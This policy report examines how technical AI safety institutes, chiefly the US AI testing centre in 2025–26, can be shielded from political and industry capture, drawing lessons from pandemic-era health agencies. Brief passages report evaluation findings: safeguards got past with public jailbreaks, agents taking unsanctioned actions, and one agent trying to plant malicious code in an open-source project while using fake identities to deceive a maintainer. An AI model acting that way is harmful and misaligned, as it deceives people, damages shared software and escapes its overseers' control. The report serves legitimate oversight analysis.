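# Protecting technical AI safety agencies from political capture during a crisis

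## What AI safety agencies do and what political capture means

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, usually without power to regulate them. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and Japan established a third in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) counted seven jurisdictions with an institute or similar body by October 2024. The other four were the European Union, Canada, France and Singapore.

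The British body was renamed the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The American body, a unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department, opened as the AI Safety Institute. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. This report uses "US AI testing centre" for it under all three names.

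An AI safety agency is part of the government that its findings may embarrass. Whoever drafts its charter has to assume that its political superiors will eventually want a finding changed, hidden or never produced, possibly during an emergency. This report calls superiors who want that a "hostile leadership", whatever their party. The agency has to be designed to stay useful under such a leadership.

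### From access to report

AI safety agencies need permission to test a model before release, because developers keep their newest models on computers they control. In August 2024 the US AI testing centre signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after their release, according to Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025). The centre added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, as NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) reports that under these newer agreements developers may hand over versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Testers need such versions to find out whether a model that refuses a question about nerve agents may still be able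 to answer it.

The agencies then test the models. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists the main areas as cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards, and influence over people. Testers set tasks in each area and compare the results with those of other models. In November 2024, for example, the US centre published a pre-release evaluation of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, comparing it with its predecessor and two OpenAI models. According to Brookings, the centre found improved capability in every area, and its researchers got past the safeguards with publicly available "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse.

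More recent tests involve agents, models that act on their own with tools and credentials. Over four days in July 2026, the UK institute ran 122 tests and recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created false online identities to win over a maintainer. The attempt failed. The institute had allowed internet access and disabled the developers' cyber safeguards to measure maximum ability, so the numbers are a poor guide to ordinary use. A summary of these results could easily overstate the danger by omitting the test conditions or understate it by omitting the worst case.

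Finally, the agency reports its findings. Developers can use them to strengthen safeguards, and security agencies and policymakers can use them in their own decisions. The public has usually been the last to receive them. The UK institute acknowledged in the AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies for its first two years. By then it had tested more than 30 models. The institute can release findings much faster. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 and withheld it from the public over hacking fears, the institute was the only non-American government body with access, and it released findings within six days, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

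### Why most institutes have no power to compel

The first institutes cannot demand access to a model or stop its release. Araujo and colleagues see advantages in this, because a small expert group without regulatory duties can hire well and keep up with a fast-changing field, while a regulator needs procedures, appeals and lawyers, and attracts political fights. The EU AI Office is the exception, since it both regulates the European market and evaluates models.

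Voluntary access is more reliable than it sounds. Companies know that refusing may lead to stricter rules later, and a request from the government carries weight. Brookings points to a precedent at NIST, which has ranked facial recognition algorithms that developers submit voluntarily since 2017. The comparison is imperfect because a good ranking helps sell facial recognition software, while an AI developer benefits less from an official finding that its model has strong hacking capabilities.

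Critics think the voluntary system is no longer enough. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, called for a regulator with power to compel access. The group argued that the UK's AI Security Institute had excellent technical capacity but no connection to regulatory action. The British AI minister has defended the voluntary system without ruling out legislation, eWeek reports.

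An AI safety institute can influence decisions only through its findings, so whoever controls the findings controls all of its influence. A regulator, by contrast, can still refuse a licence after a minister has watered down its reports.

### Political capture and industry capture

Political capture occurs when political leaders control an agency's findings, its staff or whether it speaks publicly, for their own ends. A minister can do this by dismissing the director, cutting the budget or holding back a report. Industry capture occurs when the companies the agency examines have the same control. They can gain it by offering jobs to the agency's staff or denying the agency access to their next model.

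The work requires some closeness to companies, which Araujo and colleagues listed in 2024 as a possible threat to impartiality. When the US centre took its second name, NIST (2025) described it as "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. Government". That role exposes the centre to industry capture even if no politician interferes with its results. Political and industry capture can also occur together. Critics of the centre's recent informal reporting line to the White House fear both politicised decisions and findings toned down to suit the technology industry, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

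The distinction between political capture and capture by companies matters in practice because reducing one can worsen the other. An institute that becomes more independent of ministers loses some of the government backing that gets it access to companies, and may then depend more on the companies' goodwill.

### Direction and interference

Capture is a condition, but most arguments about it start with a single act of political interference. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine wrote the standard American definition of interference in 2017 for statistical agencies. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, adapted it for health agencies. GAO's *CARES Act* (2023) defines interference as pressure from politicians that "seeks to undermine" the agency's fairness, its neutrality between parties or its professional judgement.

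GAO applied this definition with a panel of 11 experts. They agreed that elected leaders and their appointees have a proper role, and that nothing fully insulates an agency from politics. An appointee may encourage an agency to speed up a project or prioritize it. One panellist added that leaders may also weigh risks and trade-offs. They may not distort the science behind a decision. By the same standard, a minister can legitimately tell an AI safety institute to drop other work and test a new model's hacking ability by Friday, but having the measured success rate lowered before publication would be interference.

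From May to December 2020, a political appointee outside the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) requested edits to articles in the agency's main scientific publication, the *Morbidity and Mortality Weekly Report*, before they were published. GAO did not determine whether this was interference, and the health department would neither confirm nor deny the account, but a House subcommittee later released emails documenting the contacts. Under the National Academies' wording, an attempt counts as interference even if it fails.

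The words "seeks to" make that definition depend on intent, which is hard to prove when an official says he was only improving the prose. The health department told GAO in June 2023 that it used a broader definition, which also includes influence that in fact undermines professional judgment and applies to the communication of science as well as its conduct. A charter would do better with the broader definition because it also covers findings that are withheld without being altered.

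Some cases are hard to judge under either wording. In February 2021 a teachers' union suggested language for the CDC's guidance on reopening schools, and the published guidance included it. The CDC's director testified that the agency had sought input from more than 50 groups. The panel thought consultation was proper but faulted the lack of openness about it.

### Independence in law and in practice

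Statutory independence is legislated protection from political control, and it takes several forms. A no-instruction rule bars ministers from telling an agency how to do its work or what to conclude. Under for-cause removal, an official can be dismissed only for stated reasons, such as neglect or misconduct. Staggered terms end in different years, so a new government cannot replace a whole board at once. Default publication requires the agency to publish its results unless a listed exception applies. A comply-or-explain rule requires leaders to follow the agency's advice or give public reasons for departing from it.

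De facto independence is how free the agency is in practice, which can be more or less than the law provides. Former officials told GAO that before the pandemic the CDC had never shown drafts of its weekly report to outsiders. This custom was unwritten, but it protected the editors well. The agency dropped it in May 2020, which let the appointee see the articles, and restored it on 20 January 2021, the day the presidency changed hands.

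The opposite failure happened at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had written procedures for ending a research grant. In 2020 it terminated a grant for work on bat coronaviruses. A senior official testified that NIH did so because it was told to, and he later confirmed that the order came from the White House. The health department's inspector general found that NIH had not followed its proper procedures. A custom can be dropped quickly if no rule backs it, but even a written rule may not do much unless people are willing to invoke it. GAO found in 2022 that health agency staff saw potential interference and did not report it, some because they feared retaliation and others because they did not know how.

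### Why a crisis raises the risk

An institute's findings mostly interest specialists in quiet times. In a crisis they also bear on whether leaders had warning, whether their policy is working and who is to blame, so a bad result does leaders far more political damage.

Haste adds to the pressure. In March 2020 President Trump said that trials of two malaria drugs against COVID-19 were encouraging and that Americans would have them almost immediately. About a week later a federal research authority sponsored a request for emergency authorisation, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) granted it in two days. The FDA revoked it about three months later, after a large randomised trial showed no benefit. In 2021 health department leaders under President Biden announced booster shots for all fully vaccinated adults before the CDC's advisory committee had met to consider them. Both times,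 officials made the promise before the reviewers had decided, so the reviewers could only confirm it or contradict their superiors in public.

Emergencies also create new channels for political influence. The CDC said it shared its drafts as part of the "whole-of-government" response to the pandemic, and this was partly good coordination. Leaders may also set up an ad hoc advisory body, an expert group created for one emergency outside the standing institutions, and take their advice from it. All this makes interference harder to recognise. GAO's panel noted that acting on incomplete evidence, normally a warning sign, may be right in an emergency.

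On 3 August 2026, a White House official said the administration had settled the details of voluntary tests of AI models' hacking abilities. Days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. The official did not immediately say how the government would report the test results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*).

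### How far the comparison with health agencies goes

No AI safety institute has yet gone through an emergency on the scale of COVID-19. Public health agencies have, and they resemble the institutes in the relevant way: experts inside the executive branch produce technical findings, and the politicians above them must act on those findings or explain them away. The evidence also involves both parties, since three of the six cases GAO gave its panel date from the Trump administration and three from the Biden administration.

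AI safety agencies differ from public health agencies first in who holds the evidence. Hospitals, universities and foreign governments can all count infections, so a suppressed figure tends to surface somewhere, whereas companies hold the evidence on AI. Governments also test models, so the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) overstates the problem when it says that safety claims rest entirely on tests by companies or vendors they select. But government tests still need a model that a company has agreed to provide. Outsiders can examine a model once it is on sale, but not the version without safeguards, nor a model like Mythos that the developer holds back. A country can also lose access for reasons of national interest. Researchers told British MPs in July 2026 that the UK cannot rely on continued access to the most advanced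 systems, according to Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament* (2026). A hostile leadership can therefore prevent a finding from being made at all by letting an access agreement lapse, an option that health ministers mostly lack.

AI safety agencies also differ in how much they can safely publish. A table of infections by county rarely helps anyone do harm, but a full account of how a model broke into a bank's network might. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that only governments can run national security evaluations, because these need very sensitive knowledge. Any workable charter must therefore let the agency keep some findings secret to protect the public, but officials could easily use the same exception to hide embarrassing results.

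Finally, the institutes are new and small. The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and the US centre gets $10 million. By comparison, the federal preparedness office, one of the four health agencies GAO studied, had 1,879 full-time employees in 2023. Age matters as much as size, because an institute founded in 2023 has hardly any former chiefs to speak up for it. By contrast, when word got out of the edits to the CDC's weekly report, three of the report's former editors-in-chief protested in a leading medical journal.

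All three differences leave an AI safety institute more exposed than a health agency. A safeguard that failed at the CDC would therefore probably fail at an institute too. Even a safeguard that worked at the CDC still needs checking, because it may not work where companies hold the evidence, secrecy applies and the staff is tiny.

### The test

Any technical AI safety agency, under any government, can be judged by whether it still produces, keeps and communicates sound findings. To produce them, it needs access to models, competent staff and the freedom to choose its methods. It also needs to keep the raw results and dated drafts, so that a later reader can see what changed and at whose request. It has to communicate the findings to whoever can act on them, sometimes the public and sometimes only a developer or a security agency.

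An agency still passes the test when leaders read its findings and openly decide otherwise. The CDC's director, for example, was free to depart from the advisory committee's recommendations on boosters, and in part did. An agency can keep its budget and director and still fail if its findings stop coming out.

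## What happened to the US AI testing centre in 2025 and 2026

Between June 2025 and November 2026 the US AI testing centre changed its name twice and lost two directors, and officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models. Some of these changes were ordinary political direction, and several of the most serious claims rest on unnamed sources. None of the changes needed a vote in Congress, and all were easy to make because the centre had almost no legal protection.

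### A new name and mission

The Commerce Department set up the centre at President Biden's direction, without a founding statute. President Trump rescinded Biden's main executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, but the centre survived. In late May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported, citing two unnamed sources, that the centre would be renamed. One had seen a draft press release in which the centre's duties were largely unchanged.

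In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the centre would be renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety". He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). He had sounded friendlier to testing a few days earlier, when he told an awards ceremony on 27 May that people wanted somewhere to ask whether a model was safe, according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. He added that the government would not regulate.

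NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the centre's current mission, which is the one Lutnick announced with small changes of wording. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of national security risks, chiefly cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons. It examines foreign models for backdoors and hidden influence. It also represents American interests abroad to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology.

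That last task fits badly with the others, because an agency that argues against foreign regulation of American AI has a reason to play down the faults it finds in American models. Otherwise the centre changed less than Lutnick's language suggested. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the change as the old core mission under a new name, and the centre's work over the next year supported this reading. It published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and another in May 2026.

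Lutnick was entitled to do this by the standard of GAO's expert panel, and renaming the centre does not change its test results. But if a founding statute had listed the centre's functions, only Congress could have abolished a testing duty, though Lutnick could still have made Chinese models the top priority.

### Two directors in three months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run the centre. It is well established that he was removed within days, but the reason is not, and accounts of how it happened differ. Mitchell's sources said the department picked someone else while Burns was still completing his entry formalities. A Commerce official said only that the department had decided to go in a different direction. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, cites a *Washington Post* report that Burns was asked to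 resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. An Associated Press story carried by ABC News says the department hired and then fired him.

The reported reason is plausible because Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration at the time. The company had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared it a supply chain risk. Caution about such a candidate is also reasonable because a director may go easy on a former employer's models, but an agency can keep him out of those evaluations. The same concern would have applied to OpenAI, and the account MeriTalk relays does not mention his work there.

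No law specified what qualifications or conflicts of interest the department should consider, and no rule requiring cause for dismissal prevented it from removing Burns quickly. How much such a rule could achieve now depends partly on *Trump v. Slaughter*, a Supreme Court case about the president's power to dismiss officials. Even a weak rule, such as one requiring the department to give written reasons, would have made clear whether it objected to Burns's conflicts of interest or to his former employer's politics.

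His replacement was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration. Fall's resignation became public three months later, on 20 July. Johnson reports in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* that the Commerce Department confirmed the resignation but gave no details of the circumstances. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment was always meant to be temporary (*Trump AI security agency head resigns*), but the department's April statement, as Mitchell quoted it, had simply called Fall the "next Director". A published term of office would have shown whether the appointment was temporary.

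Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has been the centre's acting head since Fall left. NIST (2026) announced his confirmation as NIST director on 6 July, two weeks before he took on the centre. The Commerce Department said in July that it expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but ABC News reported on 8 November, almost 16 weeks after Fall resigned, that the centre still didn't have one.

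Raman is a former dean of engineering at Purdue University and does not seem to have been chosen for political loyalty. But he also has to run the rest of NIST, and his superiors can end his acting appointment at any time by naming someone else. Leaving the post vacant also lets them avoid choosing a director who might object to their next instruction. A charter could prevent this by setting a deadline for filling the post and requiring the centre's senior career scientist to serve in the meantime.

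### The June order on classified testing

On 2 June 2026, while Fall was still director, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which changed how the government would test the most capable models (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack, and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA, which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models qualify. Within the same 60 days, the three bodies also had to design a voluntary scheme under which developers give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the government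 helps to choose. The order may not be read as creating compulsory licensing.

The order does not name the US AI testing centre. The three lead bodies must consult the Commerce Department, through the director of NIST, while they design the system. But for the NSA director's decision on whether a model crosses the threshold, the order lists only two White House officials, the head of CISA and representatives of the defence department as the people to consult, which leaves out Commerce. The centre's mission also limits it to leading unclassified evaluations, so the most sensitive hacking tests now fall outside what it leads.

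The centre may still do much of the technical work. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) pointed out that the order left unclear which organisations should carry out technical tasks such as building the benchmark. Johnson reported in July that the White House had made the centre one of its main ways of judging whether a model was a step change in ability. That is a real role, but the centre holds it only through the goodwill of whoever runs the process.

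Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense because adversaries who knew its contents could work out which attacks the government can and cannot detect. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) accepts this point but criticizes the order on other grounds. The NSA also has expertise in hacking that a small civilian unit could not easily match.

Hickok objects that the order provides no check on the secrecy. It does not require an unclassified summary for Congress and gives GAO no role. Participating companies would presumably learn how their own models scored, but outside researchers could not know where the threshold lies or whether the NSA applies it consistently. Hickok contrasts this with drug approvals and vehicle safety, where the government publishes its criteria and outsiders can eventually review the records. The comparison is a little unfair,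 because crash-test data would not help an attacker. But inspectors with security clearance could check how officials use a benchmark while keeping it secret, and the order does not provide for that either.

The administration has also acted against a model by another route, requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service. Sound technical findings matter most in decisions like this, but no law requires anyone to consult the centre first, and no comply-or-explain rule requires those who ignore its view to respond publicly.

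### The reported halt to publication

On 9 June, a week after the order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while they put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarised the story and described a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, wrote that the centre had been told to stop the reports rather than pause them, citing several people familiar with the matter.

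The order does not require a halt. It makes one process classified, the benchmarking of hacking ability, and does not mention the centre's other reports. If the *Journal*'s sources are right, officials went further than the president's order required. Their motive is uncertain. They may have wanted to avoid leaking something sensitive while the rules were unsettled, or one group of officials may have been prevailing in a dispute with another. There is no public evidence that they disliked a particular finding.

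The centre also continued to publish some work. Its page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, a week after the *Journal*'s story. The centre has also continued to issue guidance. NIST lists recommended practices for responding to incidents during AI training and testing, and a draft, open for comment until 22 February 2027, on how to measure "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using a model. ABC News's statement in November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" is therefore too broad. The missing reports seem to be mainly those on leading American models.

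That pattern could have an innocent explanation. American developers share unreleased models in confidence, whereas GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model that anyone can download and test, so a report on it reveals little and breaks no promise to a company. A less innocent explanation is that a report on a Chinese model is unlikely to embarrass anyone in Washington. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation applies, because either would lead to the same list of publications and officials have not had to give reasons for withholding any report.

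The centre had published its earlier evaluations by custom. The Congressional Research Service notes that the centre's 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing. The custom was as easy to drop as the CDC's custom on drafts had been. Under a default publication rule, officials would at least have had to name the exception they relied on to withhold each report.

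The clearest request for a change came from a senator in the president's own party, Ted Budd of North Carolina. On 26 June he wrote to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. His main argument was competition with China (Budd, 2026). He wrote that the centre had publicly compared Chinese models with American ones and found serious security flaws in DeepSeek's, which helped American businesses avoid them. Its open findings also helped other researchers build better tests.

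Budd accepted the security case. He praised the NSA's expertise and warned that adversaries might steal American technology or sabotage it with poisoned data. He asked that the two agencies work together and that officials allow the centre to publish its research "to the extent possible". That qualifier leaves room for a great deal of secrecy. The headline of the press release, Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), omits the qualifier.

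His letter cites the *Journal* as its source, so it does not confirm that a halt was ordered. The order is also unclear about who may release a finding. Budd read it as letting the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. The text lets the director decide which models are covered, but it says only that assessments should be shared "as appropriate".

ABC News dates the questions from Congress to August, but Budd's letter shows that at least one senator was asking in June. By August OpenAI had also urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Such backing is useful when the centre's budget is contested, but relying on it would make the centre more vulnerable to industry capture.

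The rules of the new testing scheme are secret as well. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that many details remained confidential. The administration finished the voluntary framework that month but had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A nonprofit, the Protect Democracy Project, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September, but the Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Freedom of information law is the main tool outsiders have when an agency has no duty to publish, and here it has been slow and has so far produced little.

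### A second name and a line to the White House

On 29 September Trump signed an order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage (The White House, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026). Within two weeks, the centre had its third name. The change was mostly in vocabulary, with "SI" replacing "AI" throughout the mission statement. But a new name every year or so makes it harder for a small agency to build a reputation, which is one of its few defences.

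The more important change that autumn was to who directs the centre. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to help manage the centre. The claims come from an unnamed White House official and an unnamed senior Commerce official, and Reuters could not immediately reach the White House or the department for comment.

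If the timing is right, the White House was helping to run the centre from about April, before the reported halt to publication. Budd's letter fits this account, since he addressed his request to Kratsios and Cairncross and only copied Lutnick, the secretary formally in charge.

The Associated Press story of 8 November gave a similar but less specific account. Two former officials said that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to an unnamed White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions. Formally, the centre remained part of the Commerce Department, with Raman as its acting head.

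There is a reasonable case for the arrangement. The White House official quoted by The Information blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the people making decisions on AI. Others told the Associated Press that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The centre could use both, since it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has lost staff. The June order added to the government's testing work but relied on existing appropriations. Because the centre can only advise, it also has good reason to want access to decision-makers.

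Critics, however, fear that the centre's findings will be muted. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped such powerful institutions would have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. The story gives no example of an altered finding, so the fear is about what the arrangement permits. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, but pointed to a new Super Intelligence Force and a report on risks that Trump had commissioned from his science advisers.

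Both sides could be right, since closeness may help an agency to be heard but also make it less willing to deliver bad news. The informality is harder to defend, because a White House aide who asks for a change over the phone may leave no record, and a later investigator would struggle to tell a legitimate priority from interference. A no-instruction rule would still let the White House set the centre's priorities, and if the law also required instructions to be in writing, coordination could continue much as before.

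The centre was only ever independent in practice, never formally, and it had little of that independence left by November, although the Associated Press calls it "an independent division" of the Commerce Department.

### What Congress could fix, and the five weak points

Some members of Congress want to establish the centre in law. MeriTalk reports that Jay Obernolte, a Republican representative from California, has called for a law that would make it a permanent unit within NIST. In July, the Congressional Research Service listed two broader proposals. One was a bill to require evaluation of certain AI models before deployment. The other was a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would outline how to assess frontier models and test their security.

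Permanence would help, but it would have prevented very little of what happened in 2026. The administration never tried to abolish the centre that year. A law that merely required the centre to exist would have left officials free to drop Burns, leave the director's post empty, hold back reports and redirect the staff. A charter has to deal with five weak points separately:

- Form: no statute fixes the centre's existence, name or duties, and no rule limits the instructions that the commerce secretary or the White House can give it.
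- Head: the director has no required qualifications, fixed term or protection from dismissal, and the department faces no deadline for filling a vacancy.
- Money and staff: the budget is small, with no guarantee that it will grow with the workload, and the White House can reportedly take over the centre's senior people.
- Publication: the centre has no legal duty to publish its evaluations, so officials can stop them without giving a reason or an end date.
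- Place in decisions: the NSA's director can classify a model as dangerous, or decline to, without consulting the centre, and nobody who ignores its findings has to explain why.

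## What the pandemic comparisons show about independence

The US AI testing centre's troubles show where an agency can be vulnerable, but not which rules would have protected it. Finding that out requires comparing agencies that faced the same pressure under different rules. The COVID-19 pandemic came close to allowing that comparison, because from early 2020 nearly every government faced the same virus and needed figures from its own experts, who worked under very different laws and customs.

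Some researchers have since compared governments by interviewing advisers or reading official records in three or four countries. This can uncover how interference happens but leaves few cases to generalise from. Others compared official death counts with independent estimates in as many as 158 countries, but those studies measure broad features of a political system, such as democracy, rather than the terms of an agency's charter. None of the work discussed here scored the legal protections of health agencies and then measured how freely the agencies behaved, so it gives no estimate of how much freedom a given protection provides.

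### Four countries, 52 interviews

For *Managing the politics of health data during COVID-19* (2026), Howard, Davies and colleagues interviewed 52 senior officials and expert advisers in 2023 and 2024 (16 in Australia, 9 in Sweden, 13 in the UK and 14 in the US) and read official inquiries. They chose four rich democracies with strong health expertise so that differences in how politicians treated data would be hard to attribute to a lack of skill.

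They sorted the four countries' systems for producing official statistics by whether statisticians work apart from or alongside the people who use their figures, and by whether a central authority steers their work. Each country had a different combination.

| Country | Type of system | How it is organised | Political handling of pandemic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Utilitarian | Statistical units sit in separate agencies, and the centre gives each a clear task | No evidence of deliberate manipulation |
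| Australia | Centralised | One independent statistics bureau dominates | Little evidence of manipulation, some withholding |
| UK | Pluralist | Most units sit inside ministries, with little central steering | Disputes over secrecy and the use of advice |
| US | Autonomous | Many agencies run their own, often overlapping programmes | Clear selective use to mislead the public |

Sweden's Public Health Agency analysed the data, recommended policy and briefed the public without politicians beside it. The constitution also bars ministers from directing an agency's daily work. A health ministry official told researchers that, from the political side, it could be frustrating not to have the entire mandate. This suggests that the rule constrained ministers, since they would have had little reason for frustration if they hadn't wanted more control. But the same official said the ministry's first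 impulse was to trust the agency. Both the rule and ministers' willingness to defer could therefore explain the agency's independence, and one official's recollection isn't enough to tell how much each mattered.

Interviewees in Australia did not think politicians had tried to mislead the public with data, but they said governments had withheld information. One said the Australian government's default was not to share. Earlier research that the team cites found that officials in some state health departments were reluctant to give data to outside modellers because they feared embarrassing the politicians they worked for. The federal government engaged a single outside institution to model the pandemic, and the public could not see the assumptions and data behind the work. An agency in that position fails to communicate its findings even if it never has to alter a figure.

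British modellers complained that they advised the government but rarely learned what happened to their advice. Some politicians and media figures believed that the country could safely reach "herd immunity" through infection, and one adviser said this belief delayed decisions on tests and lockdowns.

According to published accounts that Howard and colleagues draw on, the Trump administration undermined reporting systems connected to the CDC, refused data to outside experts and made selective use of the data it did publish. Deborah Birx, who coordinated the White House response, described officials slicing the data to show only short stretches of improvement. The interviews add less evidence than their number suggests, because few of the American interviewees wanted to discuss manipulation. Some also criticised the Biden administration. One thought its officials wanted a "good news story"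 about updated boosters despite little evidence that they helped.

The American result complicates any ranking of countries by independence, because the system that the researchers classed as autonomous produced the clearest abuse. They say its agencies had historically maintained that autonomy, which does not guarantee that the agencies will keep it. The label covers the whole national statistical system, while the CDC answers to a cabinet secretary. The many overlapping data sources also helped politicians, who could pick the figures that suited them.

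The typology has only one country in each category, so any difference between the types could come from other differences between Sweden and the US. Each researcher also coded transcripts from only one country, so some of the contrast could come from the coders, although the team met regularly to compare interpretations. The study therefore gives much stronger evidence about how political pressure reaches data than about which system resists it.

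### Autonomy and openness in Britain, France and Germany

In *Role of scientific advice in covid-19 policy* (2022), Jarman, Rozenblum and colleagues used public documents to compare who advised governments and how much outsiders could learn about the advice. They distinguished autonomy from transparency. Advisers have autonomy if they can go beyond the questions ministers ask and raise problems ministers have not foreseen. A system is transparent if the public knows who gave advice, what they said and what interests they had.

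They judged Germany the most transparent of the countries they compared and France the most opaque, with Scotland and Wales somewhat more open than the UK government. They based these ratings on their own reading of the documents, with no numerical scale, so another team might rate the middle cases differently. The ratings for Germany and France are easier to accept, because Germany's public health institute, the Robert Koch Institute, published daily surveillance reports and risk assessments, while France took many of its main decisions in a defence council whose proceedings were secret.

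The British case shows that scientific advice can become more transparent without becoming more autonomous. The main British panel, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), met when the government wanted advice, and the government chose its members, set its terms of reference and supplied its secretariat. Under political pressure, ministers eventually released members' names and minutes. Autonomy did not improve, and the government abolished its public health agency for England during the pandemic. But the openness let voters see that ministers were responsible when they decided in May 2021, against SAGE's advice, not to require masks in English schools.

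SAGE's early advice on lockdown illustrates the risk that experts will adjust their advice to what ministers will accept without being told to. A rule against ministerial instructions would not prevent this. The group concluded that an immediate lockdown was not viable because the public would not tolerate it. Jarman and colleagues found the social science behind this conclusion poorly specified, and they thought SAGE's advice sometimes seemed to anticipate the government's objections. The government's chief scientific adviser and a leading modeller on the panel later said that an earlier lockdown would probably have saved lives. An AI safety institute could similarly call a worrying result preliminary because a minister has just announced a deal with the developer.

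Two years later, *From evidence to advice in France, Germany, and the UK* (Jarman, Falkenbach and colleagues, 2024), by much the same team, reconstructed events in the three countries in more detail. It found that German law defines the main institutes' relations with government and names the Robert Koch Institute as the main adviser on preventing the spread of serious infectious diseases. It concluded that this arm's-length system "probably" helped policymaking and might have made it easier for the federal government and the states to agree. This caution is appropriate because Germany also differs from France and Britain in its federal structure and coalition politics, and three cases are too few to separate the effects of these differences.

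The 2024 study also found that even the relatively autonomous German advisers did not volunteer answers outside their formal remit. A charter that limits an institute to a narrow list of topics may therefore keep it from speaking about the next danger, even if no one orders it to stay quiet. The study found that all three governments liked private advice that responded quickly to their political needs. The German government spent €433 million on consultants and support services in 2020, 46 per cent more than the year before. Even when legal protection keeps an agency speaking, leaders can still turn to other advisers.

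### When governments follow the advice

In *Evidence-Based Policymaking in Times of Acute Crisis*, Hadorn, Sager and colleagues (2022) instead examined which governments used scientific advice. They compared Germany, Italy and Switzerland during the second wave of infections, from October 2020 to January 2021, using newspapers, policy documents and records of the advice given.

The researchers distinguished expertise from evidence. They defined expertise as the judgement of people who know a field, which can be given in conversation the same afternoon, and evidence as written research that others can check, which takes longer. Before the pandemic, Germany and Italy had relied mainly on expertise and Switzerland on commissioned studies. As the researchers expected, the governments that were used to relying on expertise absorbed advice more easily in the crisis. Germany and Italy largely adopted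 what their advisers recommended, while Switzerland ignored important parts of the advice it received.

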